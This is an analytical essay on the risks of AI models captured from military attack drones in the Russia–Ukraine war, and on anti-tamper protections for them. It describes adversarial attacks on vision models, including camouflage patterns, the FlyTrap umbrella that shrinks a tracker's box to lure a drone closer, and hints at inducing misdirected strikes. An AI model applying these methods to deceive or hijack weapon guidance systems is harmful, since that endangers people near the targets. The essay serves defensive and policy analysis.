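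The slides call strong encryption an essential mitigation. Their examples are mostly about hacking, including commercial drones that sent data unencrypted, and encryption works well there. It does less for a captured model, because the drone needs access to the key to decrypt and use the weights. Encrypting the weights therefore helps only while the hardware can keep that key from the enemy. The Department of Energy (2021) described its broader AI Risk Management Playbook as covering more than 100 risks and mitigations.

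In a study for the US Air Force, the National Academies focus more on the model itself. They recommend red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system as an enemy would, and then training the model against the weaknesses they find. This doesn't depend on keeping the model from the enemy, as long as the testers have a copy.

The most recent of these documents, the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), lists physical access, full access to the model and the training of a substitute model among the threats to AI systems in use. It recommends securing the system's operating environment with measures such as access checks, cryptography and monitoring. The army can secure the environment of a server in a guarded building, but not that of a drone lying in an enemy field. For AI systems that give American forces a technical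 advantage, the guide also refers to the department's policy on anti-tamper, the measures that delay or prevent the study of captured equipment.

For weapons, the guide mainly explains how to get a system authorised before use, which includes putting evidence of the model's security in the file. It also covers the end of a system's life, when those disposing of it must account for the model's weights and test results so that nothing sensitive leaves the department's control. But if a drone's life ends in a crash behind enemy lines, nobody is there to erase the weights on board.

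## What can an enemy do with a captured model?

An enemy who recovers a drone can study its hardware, work out what its model looks for, search for inputs that defeat the model, or retrain the model for their own weapons. Each of these is generally harder than the one before, and only retraining strictly requires the weights. As of November 2026, there is no public case of anyone using weights from a captured weapon to build a fielded countermeasure. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an army that had done it would have reason to keep it secret so that the other side kept flying the same model.

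| Use | What the enemy needs | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Study the hardware | Wreckage, preferably from several drones | No |
| Infer what the model looks for | Records of attacks, or a working drone to test | No, but they give a surer answer |
| Find inputs that defeat it | A working drone or a substitute network, and field trials | No, but they can help a great deal |
| Retrain it | The architecture, the input processing, labelled pictures and a suitable camera and chip | Yes |

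The best public case to test this against is the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian trucks far behind the front. Russia has recovered many Hornets, and its trucks have appeared in paint that may be meant to confuse the drones.

### Studying the wreckage

The Hornet drone's manufacturer does not publish even general specifications, but *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, described the drone in detail using media reports and what Russians had published about the debris. The Russians had identified the motor, the battery cells, two daytime cameras, the satellite-navigation receiver, the radio bands and warheads weighing from 0.2 to 4 kilograms.

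Russia can use much of this without reading any software. Typical Russian drone detectors may miss the Hornet because of the radio bands it uses, and a better detector would have to cover those bands. The navigation receiver had no extra shielding against jamming, so Shumlianskyi inferred that the drone uses it mainly as a backup or to notice interference. If he is right, jamming satellite signals will not stop a Hornet. Because the drone has daytime cameras, Russians might try driving at night, although they have also reported attacks at dusk and an experimental thermal camera.

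In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, that Russia had captured and dismantled a Hornet but lacked the software that makes it work. The article does not explain how anyone outside Russia could know this. The memory might have burned, the drone might have erased or encrypted it, or Ukrainian observers might have assumed that Russia could not read it. Shumlianskyi mentions a programmable self-destruct mode, so some wrecks probably have no readable memory. But a Hornet can dive at its target without a radio link, so an intact one must contain at least its terminal guidance software.

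### Working out what it hunts

An enemy can learn a lot about a drone's target list by recording what the drone attacks and what it ignores. Hornets mostly attacked military equipment and vehicles, but Shumlianskyi reports that some switched in flight to attacking infantry. He inferred that mobile fire teams, the small groups that shoot at drones, might also be on the list.

But an operator could have made that switch. Shumlianskyi also reports that the operator sees prompts naming the type of each detected target and decides which one to attack. Attack records therefore show what the drone and its operator did together. To learn what the model does alone, the enemy has to run it, either on a working drone or from extracted files.

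In July Yuri Knutov, a Russian commentator and air-defence expert, claimed that Russia had got that far. Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели* (2026), on a Russian news site, reported his account. He said jamming had forced a Hornet to land undamaged, and specialists had found software in it that selected targets automatically. He said the Hornet normally attacked tanks and armoured personnel carriers, but when its battery ran low it would look for something to hit as it destroyed itself, and its rules allowed civilian vehicles. He blamed the Ukrainian military for changing the code.

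Nobody has confirmed this. The report contains no code or photographs of the software and doesn't describe any countermeasure that came out of the examination. Russian analysts already knew about the self-destruct mode from debris, so Knutov's mention of it doesn't show that anyone had read the memory. Russia also had an obvious interest in claiming that Ukraine had programmed its drones to hit civilians. RuNews24.ru's *Вскрытие «Хорнета» шокировало* (2026) repeated the story the next day in even more lurid terms, but the repetition isn't further evidence for it.

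Вести.ru's *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* reports a 19 July interview with Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer of a Russian drone centre. He said that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code, that the drone might hit a bus full of children, and that nobody could tell what the machine-vision system would do. This is hard to reconcile with Knutov's story. If Russian engineers had read the system's targeting rules by then, Kuzyakin either did not know or did not say so.

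Kuzyakin gave a calmer account in October, in remarks to the state news agency RIA Novosti reported in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He said the drone follows preset algorithms, though others had credited it with clever AI. In his account, it is programmed with its starting point, its direction and how far to fly. When it reaches the right road, it turns along it and switches on a recognition system that searches for the types of object in its database. Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026), from Russian state media, added his view that the drone can confuse similar objects; the headline gives trucks and buses as an example.

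This account may well be roughly right, but it doesn't show that Kuzyakin had seen the software. A neural network with a fixed list of classes also searches for the types of object its developers chose, and every detector sometimes confuses similar objects. Someone who had watched enough Hornet attacks could have given the same description.

His accounts also changed over the year. In June he wrote that the Hornet flew without antennas or communications, navigated and found targets by machine vision alone, and struck without a human decision, according to Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ* (2026). By October he was saying that Ukraine monitored the drones through Starlink satellite terminals on board. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that a human always authorises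 a strike. None of these statements comes with evidence outsiders could check.

### Did the zebra paint need a captured model?

Around the beginning of June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted in black and white stripes. Russia could have thought of this without opening a Hornet. Most photographs of Russian military trucks show green ones, so a striped truck would look different from most of the examples in a detector's training data if it was trained on such photographs.

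Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes will certainly affect a detector's performance if its training images didn't include them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. Neither explanation requires anyone to have known the Hornet's weights.

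Humphreys expected any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. The developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint, and the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing them to retrain it again. De Cubber gave no time frame, but his condition that the pattern be missing from the training pictures also means that a scheme can stop working, because the developers can add the pattern to those pictures. RFE/RL reported that a truck with black and white swirls had already appeared. Brave1's spokesman said that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics.

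The paint may not have worked even briefly. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* relayed a comment from Defense Express that stripes would do little for a truck in a human operator's sights, and that an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice them. УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reported Ukrainian experts' objection that navies used dazzle paint in the First World War to mislead optical rangefinders about large, distant ships, and that machine vision works quite differently. That is a good argument against the historical comparison, but a pattern that is useless against a rangefinder could still be unfamiliar to a neural network.

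The effect would depend on which part of the Hornet's software the paint had to defeat. RFE/RL describes an attack in which the operator selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then steers itself into it. Stripes could stop the AI from flagging the truck, so that a busy operator overlooks it. They would be less likely to help once the operator has selected the truck, if the drone then uses an ordinary tracker. Such a tracker searches each new frame for whatever resembles the object in the first one. It does not need to identify the object as a truck, and bold stripes might even make it easier to follow. Nobody has publicly established what kind of tracker the Hornet uses.

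The timing also suggests that the stripes were more a reaction to losses than a laboratory discovery. Vesti.bg reports that strikes in the zone where Hornets operate quadrupled between February and May, and cites a count of 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May alone. If the stripes did come from studying a captured drone, exploiting it could have taken a few months or more than a year, depending on whether the Hornet was first used in Ukraine in spring 2026, as RFE/RL reports, or in spring 2025, as Shumlianskyi does.

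Nobody has published a comparison of how often Hornets hit striped and green trucks on the same roads, so whether the paint protected trucks is unknown. Even a clear difference in hit rates would not show that Russia had the weights.

### How much do the weights help?

Zhang and colleagues' RAND study is the most useful check on what an enemy could do with full knowledge of a model. Its main finding is that attacks designed to hide objects threaten the US military less than academic research suggests, because they are hard to design without detailed knowledge of the model, they are hard to carry out in the field, and simpler tricks often work better.

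Zhang and colleagues imagined American surveillance systems searching for one valuable enemy target in camera images, radar images and intercepted radio. The Jeep in their field test could fool a camera only from close range. They estimated that the pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances where surveillance aircraft normally operate, so it could protect only something that stays more or less in one place.

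They also argued that a moving vehicle would give itself away over time. If a pattern fools the detector in 99 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle in

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second,

or about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the errors in different frames are independent, as the researchers acknowledge. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than the calculation suggests.

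For radar, they simulated fitting each vehicle with a foot-wide corner reflector, a metal shape that returns a bright echo. The detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. This crude trick did not require the model's weights. When the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56. Humphreys expected retraining to work about as well against the zebra paint, although developers can only retrain against a trick they have noticed.

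A crude method also did better on intercepted speech. Speaker-identification software was right 82 per cent of the time on ordinary recordings. An attack computed from the weights of a speech-recognition model reduced this to 70 per cent, while lowering the recordings' sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the computed attack was designed to defeat transcription, not speaker identification.

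These findings apply only partly to a weapon like the Hornet. Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet can detect a target from about 300 to 500 metres away. That is much closer than a surveillance aircraft would be, but well beyond the roughly 30 metres of altitude at which the Jeep's patterns stopped working. Paint that covers a whole truck is easier to see than a patch, and the drone sees the paint better as it dives. The RAND study also left out decoys, so it doesn't show whether an enemy could trick drones into hitting plywood or the wrong vehicle.

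An attacker who wants to steer a drone may get much more from the weights than one who only wants to hide from it. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at a security conference in February 2026, studied consumer drones that follow a person at a constant distance. The tracker draws a box around the person in each frame, and the drone moves so that the box stays the same size. The researchers printed an umbrella with a pattern that makes the tracker shrink its box onto part of the umbrella. The drone reacts as if the person were walking away, and flies closer.

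An object looks twice as tall at half the distance. If the drone starts at distance d and the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction s of its proper height, the drone will therefore settle at about

d′ = s × d.

A box of half the proper height brings the drone from 12 metres to 6 metres. The drone would stay there if the box remained at half the proper height, so the researchers designed some patterns to reduce that fraction as the drone approached.

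They first attacked four trackers whose weights they had. They tested two of these with patterns that kept shrinking the box, and both brought the drone within half a metre every time, close enough to crash into the umbrella. For safety, the drone did not fly, and an experimenter carried it forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. The researchers also report that every tracker brought the drone within the 9-metre range of a net gun every time, but this is weaker evidence because the starting distances ran from 6 to 12 metres, so some were already within range.

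Patterns designed with one tracker's weights did much worse against other trackers. On recorded video, the patterns that kept shrinking the box had an average success score of 53.6 per cent against the tracker they were designed for and 4.0 per cent against the others. But in the thumbnail experiment from the RAND study, an attacker who knew nothing about the model still did most of the damage. This is probably because there are many ways to make a classifier wrong, while the umbrella has to produce one particular error and keep producing it as the drone moves.

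Simpler patterns depended less on the weights. One that resembled a small standing person fooled all three commercial drones the researchers bought, although the researchers did not know what models the drones ran. In ten flights with each drone, it drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres six times, and made a DJI Neo crash six times and a HoverAir X1 eight times. The Neo and X1 normally follow from only about 2 metres away. None of the other umbrellas worked on them, so a working captured drone can be useful for testing disguises even if its memory is unreadable.

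Xie and colleagues' method would not transfer directly to an attack drone, which is already flying at its target and doesn't need luring closer. There would also be little time to react, because a Hornet diving at the 200 kilometres an hour Shumlianskyi gives covers 300 to 500 metres in about five to nine seconds. DJI told Military.com, in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, that its products are not intended for military purposes. The experiments still show that someone who can make a tracker err in a predictable way can control where the drone flies.

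### Reusing the model

The easiest way to reuse a captured drone is to discard its software. In *Ценный «Чернозем»*, a November 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Волков and Горбунов (2026) describe a Russian module that replaces the control unit of a captured FPV drone, a small drone that its pilot flies by live video. They report that the swap takes a few minutes and does not involve reprogramming the original unit. The new owner can therefore use the drone without learning anything about its code.

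Retraining a captured model is much more demanding. Engineers would load the weights into a matching network and continue training it on their own labelled pictures of new targets. This usually takes fewer pictures than starting from scratch, because the network keeps much of what it learned about shapes and textures. The engineers would also need to reproduce the original input processing or train the model to work with a different camera.

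The Hornet's model might not be worth reusing for Russia, which already has some drones with onboard computers. The model is presumably good at finding Russian vehicles, but Russia would need it to find Ukrainian ones. Retraining would be easier because the two armies share some Soviet designs, but Russian engineers could also start from a freely available vision network and train it on their own pictures. A retrained model may also keep some of the original's blind spots, which the original owner can look for because it still has the weights.

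The law is unlikely to stop an enemy from studying a captured model. Samuel White, a researcher in military law at UNSW Canberra, argues in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026) that a state may treat a captured model much like a captured radar. The 1907 Hague Regulations allow an army to seize movable state property that can support military operations. In White's view, a weapon's software is military property just as its hardware is, so the captor appears entitled to extract the model, analyse it and reverse-engineer it.

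White finds the later stages less settled. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. White leaves open whether a captured model becomes a new weapon once the captor has substantially retrained it, but points out that the original owner's review may offer little guidance after the model has learned from different data or been put in a different weapon. A captor that took this point seriously would have to run its own tests on the retrained model, without the original training data or test records to explain the model's mistakes.

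White also compares capturing a model to acquiring an institution's experience, because the model's weights reflect years of data collection and development. The comparison fits a seized server with many models and their data better than a crashed drone. He acknowledges that the captured platform may hold only a fraction of the capability, with the rest on remote computers and in datasets that its owner keeps updating.

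## Why put the model on the weapon at all?

Armies put the model on the drone mainly because the enemy can jam the radio, and a drone that depends on a distant pilot or computer usually fails when it loses its link. A drone that only sends video to a ground station has no model for the enemy to capture, but making a drone less dependent on its link means putting more software on board, where the enemy can capture it.

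*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington research institute CSIS, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position. Larger ones, with their own generators, cover much wider areas. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

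A drone facing a portable jammer has to steer itself only for the last few seconds. If the pilot locks onto a truck from 500 metres and the jammer reaches 300, the drone is already steering itself when the link fails. If the camera is too poor to lock on until 250 metres, the link fails before the pilot can lock on. Wide-area jamming can cut the link before the pilot has seen any target, and then the drone has to find one itself.

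Even without jamming, hills and buildings block a drone's signal, and CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

### Four ways to control a drone

| Arrangement | What jamming does | What the enemy can learn from a readable wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control by radio | Cuts the link, and the drone usually misses | Radio bands and power, but no model |
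| Control by fibre-optic cable | Nothing, because the drone has no radio link | Camera, cable and electronics, but no model |
| Onboard terminal guidance after a human picks the target | Little, if the pilot locks on before the link fails | The tracking software and any detector that supports it |
| Onboard search and selection | Nothing to the control link, because there isn't one, though it can affect satellite navigation | The detector, its target classes, and stored maps or pictures |

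The wreck of a radio-controlled weapon can still be useful to the enemy. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, examined a photograph of a modem from a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood and foam. According to RBC-Ukraine, he recognised a smaller version of the modem on three other Russian drones, with two 5-watt channels between 1300 and 1500 MHz. Studying the radio in one drone may therefore help the Ukrainians find or jam the others.

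Fibre-optic cable leaves nothing to jam and no model to capture, but it limits what a drone can do. Both armies turned to it in 2024 and early 2025 while they were struggling with machine vision, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). In November 2026, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported that Russia was increasing its use of Molniya drones on cables. The cable's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). The drone also can't fly beyond the end of its cable, and it needs a pilot for the whole flight.

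### The last 500 metres

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a terminal guidance module for small FPV drones. The module consists of a camera and a small computer board that fit where the drone's front camera usually goes. CSIS put its price at around $50 to $100. The pilot flies towards the target using a magnified view. When the target, such as a truck, appears, the pilot flips a switch, a red square surrounds it, and the module takes over. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A separate neural network keeps correcting the target's outline.

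NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* gives an eyewitness account of the company testing its own drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, in October 2026. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving down a dirt road and let go of the stick, and the drone flew to the car. The computer takes control for about the last 500 metres. The head of the test team said the drone's network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

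Even though a human picks the target, the drone carries a trained network that the enemy could capture. Another widely used Ukrainian module, the VGI-9, requires a PIN before each mission, and an enemy without it cannot use the targeting function. That would make it harder to test paint patterns against a captured drone, but a PIN alone would not stop someone from reading the memory chip.

### What Ukrainian examiners found in Russian drones

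The makers of the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, removed the pilot's link as they came to rely on the onboard computer. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported that Ukraine's Defence Intelligence had examined a V2U and found a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and computer vision. The drone had only one satellite-navigation module, and the examiners assumed that it found its way by comparing its camera's view with preloaded terrain photographs. It still had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a pilot could fly it over the mobile network.

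According to Bondar, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had this modem, but those from October and November had no way to communicate with the outside. They reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available detector that developers can train on their own pictures. The software in the wrecks also suggested that Russia was developing a version to carry supplies.

The missing modem is good evidence that no pilot was steering the later drones. It is weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because someone could have programmed a fixed point before launch. Bondar describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and attacked. But the examiners were still finding modems in V2Us a month or two later, so a pilot might have intervened. It is also unclear how observers knew what the planned mission was.

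Russia's Geran, its version of the Shahed-136, gained an onboard computer but kept its radio links. Ukrainian forces shot down one from the new MS series in June 2025. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, lists an infrared camera, another Jetson Orin, a jam-resistant satellite-navigation system and a radio modem. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said the computer could compare camera images with stored models to select targets automatically. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* says only that the computer is believed to enable target recognition. This caution seems right, because a Jetson can run many kinds of software.

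More than a year later, in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov still said full automation of the Shaheds was a matter of time. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that by December the American analyst Rob Lee was saying Russia was attacking Kyiv with AI-equipped Gerans, though automatic target recognition still made many errors.

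In the basic version of the Molniya drone, the operator locks onto a target and the drone then follows a moving, high-contrast object without identifying it. The version that Russia began using against Zaporizhzhia in 2026 has a camera and a computer but no control antenna. UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* reports that the larger Molniya-13 still transmits data digitally.

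On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone without an antenna exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says that Russia had not encrypted the drone's computer. Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images in its memory and, they said, code showing which types of target it had been trained to recognise, reportedly including propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, the wreck also gave Ukraine evidence of what Russia had meant to hit.

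All of this comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin, according to The Insider. That confirms the hardware but not what the experts said about the code.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes how Ukrainian crews shot these drones down with interceptor drones, which work without access to the target's code or model. The article also mentions a circuit that detonates the Molniya when someone opens its top cover. Some of the AI-equipped drones nevertheless failed to explode, and examiners recovered them largely intact.

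### How much is onboard guidance worth?

CSIS says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It reports that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed these figures were correct, but the figures do not come from a measured trial, and some of the companies may have had guidance systems to sell. CSIS does not say whether drones with and without guidance attacked similar targets under similar jamming. It notes that the guidance is not very precise, so a drone may reach a tank without destroying it.

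CSIS describes the improvement as "three to four times", but an increase from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold. CSIS's figure fits only if the success rate without guidance was close to 20 per cent.

The Institute for the Study of War described much less impressive performance in the first half of 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on drones near the front. Crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target, the guidance had trouble with moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. That was one manufacturer's opinion, and by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone. Still, these problems are a good reason to treat 75 per cent as what the technology might achieve in favourable conditions.

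Suppose the CSIS figures are right, and take the middle of each range. Out of 100 drones, 15 hit their targets without onboard guidance and 75 hit with it. If the enemy then uses a captured drone to develop a countermeasure that defeats a share c of the attacks that would have succeeded, the army loses its whole gain when

0.75 × (1 − c) = 0.15,

which gives c = 0.8. The enemy has to defeat four attacks in five before the army would do as well without onboard guidance.

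That is a demanding requirement for a paint scheme. If a pattern fools the drones nine times in ten but only half the trucks wear it, it defeats 45 per cent of the attacks. About 41 of the 100 drones still hit, nearly three times as many as before.

The less guidance helps, the smaller the share of strikes the enemy has to defeat to cancel its benefit. If guidance makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, the enemy has to defeat between two thirds and three quarters of them. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance. If guidance raises their rate to 75 per cent, a countermeasure that defeats between a third and three fifths of their attacks cancels the benefit.

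The calculation treats every defeated attack as a complete loss. But a pilot who still has a link might notice that the drone isn't locking on and fly it in by hand, in which case the army would keep some advantage even against a very good countermeasure. A drone that searches on its own has no pilot to take over.

The calculation leaves out the losses of any other weapons that share the model. Beskrestnov said the AI Molniyas usually run YOLOv5 and that their system looks very similar to the V2U's. If both drones carry the same weights, Ukraine could use a captured Molniya, whose materials cost less than $500, to prepare for the V2U as well. Both drones running YOLOv5 would not prove that their weights are the same, because two developers can train the same network design on different pictures.

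The enemy might get a related model without capturing a weapon. An operator of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, called its guidance software "Ira". Bondar connects this to IRRA, which the Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, uses in civilian drones that inspect pipelines and look for fires. The similar name is weak evidence, but if she is right, someone could study much of the Lancet's software on a civilian drone. An army deciding whether to put a model on a cheap drone should therefore consider how the model's capture could harm every other system that uses it.

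A more serious omission is that the calculation counts misdirected strikes as ordinary misses. According to The Insider, the drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded beside it. That error happened without anyone tricking the drone, and an enemy who knew a drone's target list and weaknesses could try to cause worse ones.

Suppose the enemy finds a marking that diverts 10 of the 75 successful attacks onto ambulances. The army still gets 65 hits on its intended targets, 50 more than it would without onboard guidance. But if it considers hitting one ambulance worse than losing five of those hits, the harm from hitting 10 ambulances outweighs the gain, even though the enemy has diverted fewer than one in seven of the successful attacks.

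### Carrying less on board

An army can reduce what it risks by loading only what the drone needs for its next mission. The list of target classes is the simplest place to start. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit whose model recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. A drone sent to hunt trucks on a supply road may not need to recognise artillery.

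A shorter list of objects to recognise does not necessarily make the drone less accurate. Ukraine's defence ministry found that small, specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than a single comprehensive one, and Ukrainian companies prefer small models because they run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. But developers should be careful about removing objects that the drone must avoid. A network that has not been trained to recognise civilian minivans may classify one as a truck. A short list also makes it easier for the enemy to work out what that particular drone was hunting.

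For a fixed target, the army could load a picture of the target instead of a detector for a whole class. A drone sent against one bridge only has to recognize that bridge, and an enemy who reads its memory learns about only one mission. Stored terrain images should also be limited, because they can reveal the route. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes the Ghost Dragon, a quadcopter that finds its position by comparing the view below it with stored satellite images. Such a drone could carry images of a strip along its planned route rather than the whole region, as long as the strip is wide enough for the drone to recover if wind pushes it off course. Loaded pictures work less well for trucks, which move and look different from different angles.

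Where a human can pick the target, a simple tracker can replace the trained detector. The basic Molniya carries no learned description of a tank, so Ukraine would learn little about Russia's training images by capturing one. But software that follows contrast cannot detect when it has moved from a vehicle to something else. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage of a Lancet that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, alongside reports of glitches in the Lancet's automatic lock-on in late 2023 and early 2024. With a simple tracker, the pilot's link also has to last until the pilot has seen the target and locked on.

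The larger model can stay off the weapon if another system finds the target. In the attacks that Bondar describes, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, which selects the target and passes its coordinates and picture to the Lancet before launch or before the final approach. However, ZALA Aero has been moving its image analysis from the ground onto the reconnaissance drones, which Ukraine can also shoot down. Those drones normally fly home, whereas every Lancet ends its flight on the enemy's side. If jamming cuts the reconnaissance drone's video, or the target drives off before the Lancet arrives, the picture is of little use, and only a weapon with its own detector could look for another target.

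## How long can hardware protection keep a captured model secret?

Hardware protection can delay an enemy from reading a captured model, but it can't keep the model secret for good, because a drone that steers itself has to carry everything it needs to run the model. The delay varies enormously. Ukrainian examiners say that reconstructing Russian technology can take them months or years, yet they could read the target classes in some Russian attack drones because the makers had not encrypted them.

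### Unlocking the model in flight

The drone's processor uses the weights on every video frame, and ordinary computation works only if they are decrypted. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for live video on a small onboard computer. While the drone is searching for targets, its electronics must therefore hold the decrypted weights somewhere, and they must also have held the key that decrypted them.

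A phone can keep its storage locked until the owner types a passcode, but a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive a key from its operator. Its designers have to build the key in, or have the crew load it before launch, and then try to keep the enemy from getting it after a crash. How well this works depends on how damaged the wreck is.

| Measure | What it does | What it assumes about the wreck |
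|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Keeps the stored model unreadable without a key | The drone is off and the key is out of reach |
| Secure boot | Lets the processor start only software with the maker's digital signature | The enemy has not got past the processor's own checks |
| Protected processor area | Keeps the key, and sometimes the model, where other software can't read it | The drone may still run, but the enemy can't study the inside of the chip |
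| Key in volatile memory | Holds the key only in memory that goes blank without power | The power failed before the enemy arrived |
| Erasure on loss of control | Wipes the key or the model after a trigger | The trigger, the battery and the electronics survived |
| Self-destruction | Destroys the memory, usually with explosive | The trigger and the charge survived and worked |

Encrypting the stored model does little on its own, because the designers then have to protect the key. Secure boot stops a captor from starting the drone with altered software that would reveal the key, though it doesn't hide anything itself. For a drone that lands in working order, the best defence is a protected area of the processor, provided the model fits inside it. On many small computers, the graphics processor that runs the network is outside the protected area, so the weights sit in ordinary memory even though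 the key is well guarded.

Volatile memory and erasure work in different kinds of crash, so it makes sense to use both. A hard impact usually cuts the power, which clears the volatile memory but may also break the erasing circuit. If jamming forces a drone down gently, the battery may still be powering the memory that holds the key, but the erasing circuit has probably survived and can wipe it.

A drone can erase an encryption key much faster than the model it protects, because a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, while a network with 7 million weights at two bytes each takes up 14 megabytes. If the drone also clears the decrypted copy from its working memory, the enemy gets neither the weights nor a working detector to test paint patterns on. If the model is encrypted but nothing is erased, the drone could still recognise trucks for anyone who switches it on.

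Choosing the trigger is harder. An attack drone carries a model because its designers expect it to lose the link, so erasing the model when the link drops would defeat the purpose. An impact, an opened case or a timer would work better. A Hornet can stay in the air for up to two hours, according to Euromaidan Press, so a timer could erase the key after two and a half hours without disrupting a normal attack. A captor who reached a crashed Hornet before then would still find the key in place.

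Self-destruction often fails when it is most needed. An attack drone found intact is usually one whose warhead failed to detonate, and a self-destruct charge on the same circuit may have failed for the same reason. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes an intact Geran-3, a jet-powered Russian drone, that ran out of fuel and landed in sand without detonating. A separate charge beside the memory chip would be more reliable, but it would add to the crew's risk of injury.

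Giving every drone its own storage key doesn't limit the damage from a capture the way separate radio keys do if all the drones hold the same model weights. The enemy has to unlock only one drone to get them.

### How the United States decides what to protect

American policy also treats delay as worthwhile. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive amended in December 2020, defines anti-tamper as engineering intended to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information. A companion instruction, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines that information as elements of a US capability that give US forces a technical advantage and would undermine American military pre-eminence if compromised. Its examples are software algorithms and specific hardware, either on the weapon or on its training or maintenance equipment.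 Neither document mentions model weights, but a detector trained on secret pictures could well qualify as critical program information.

The heads of the military departments and the Pentagon's other components identify the critical information in their programmes and set the anti-tamper requirements. The Secretary of the Air Force issues guidance for the whole Pentagon, assesses each anti-tamper plan, and gives written advice to the official who decides whether the programme may proceed. The National Security Agency confirms that the cryptography is as strong as the rest of the protection. The same rules cover exports and weapons bought for urgent needs.

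How much protection a component needs depends on exposure, threat and consequence. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the weapon, threat is the adversary's interest and skill, and consequence is the effect on American military advantage, including the time and resources needed to regain it. Huber and Scott's *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* lists foreign sales, accidental loss and capture in a conflict as ways for technology to leave American control. A one-way attack drone flies towards the enemy every time it is used, so an adversary is almost certain to obtain one.

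The consequence is less clear because it depends on how quickly the army can replace the model. If it can load a sufficiently different model within a week, it loses less when the enemy reads the old one, and the policy's reasoning would justify much less spending on anti-tamper than for a model that takes a year to replace.

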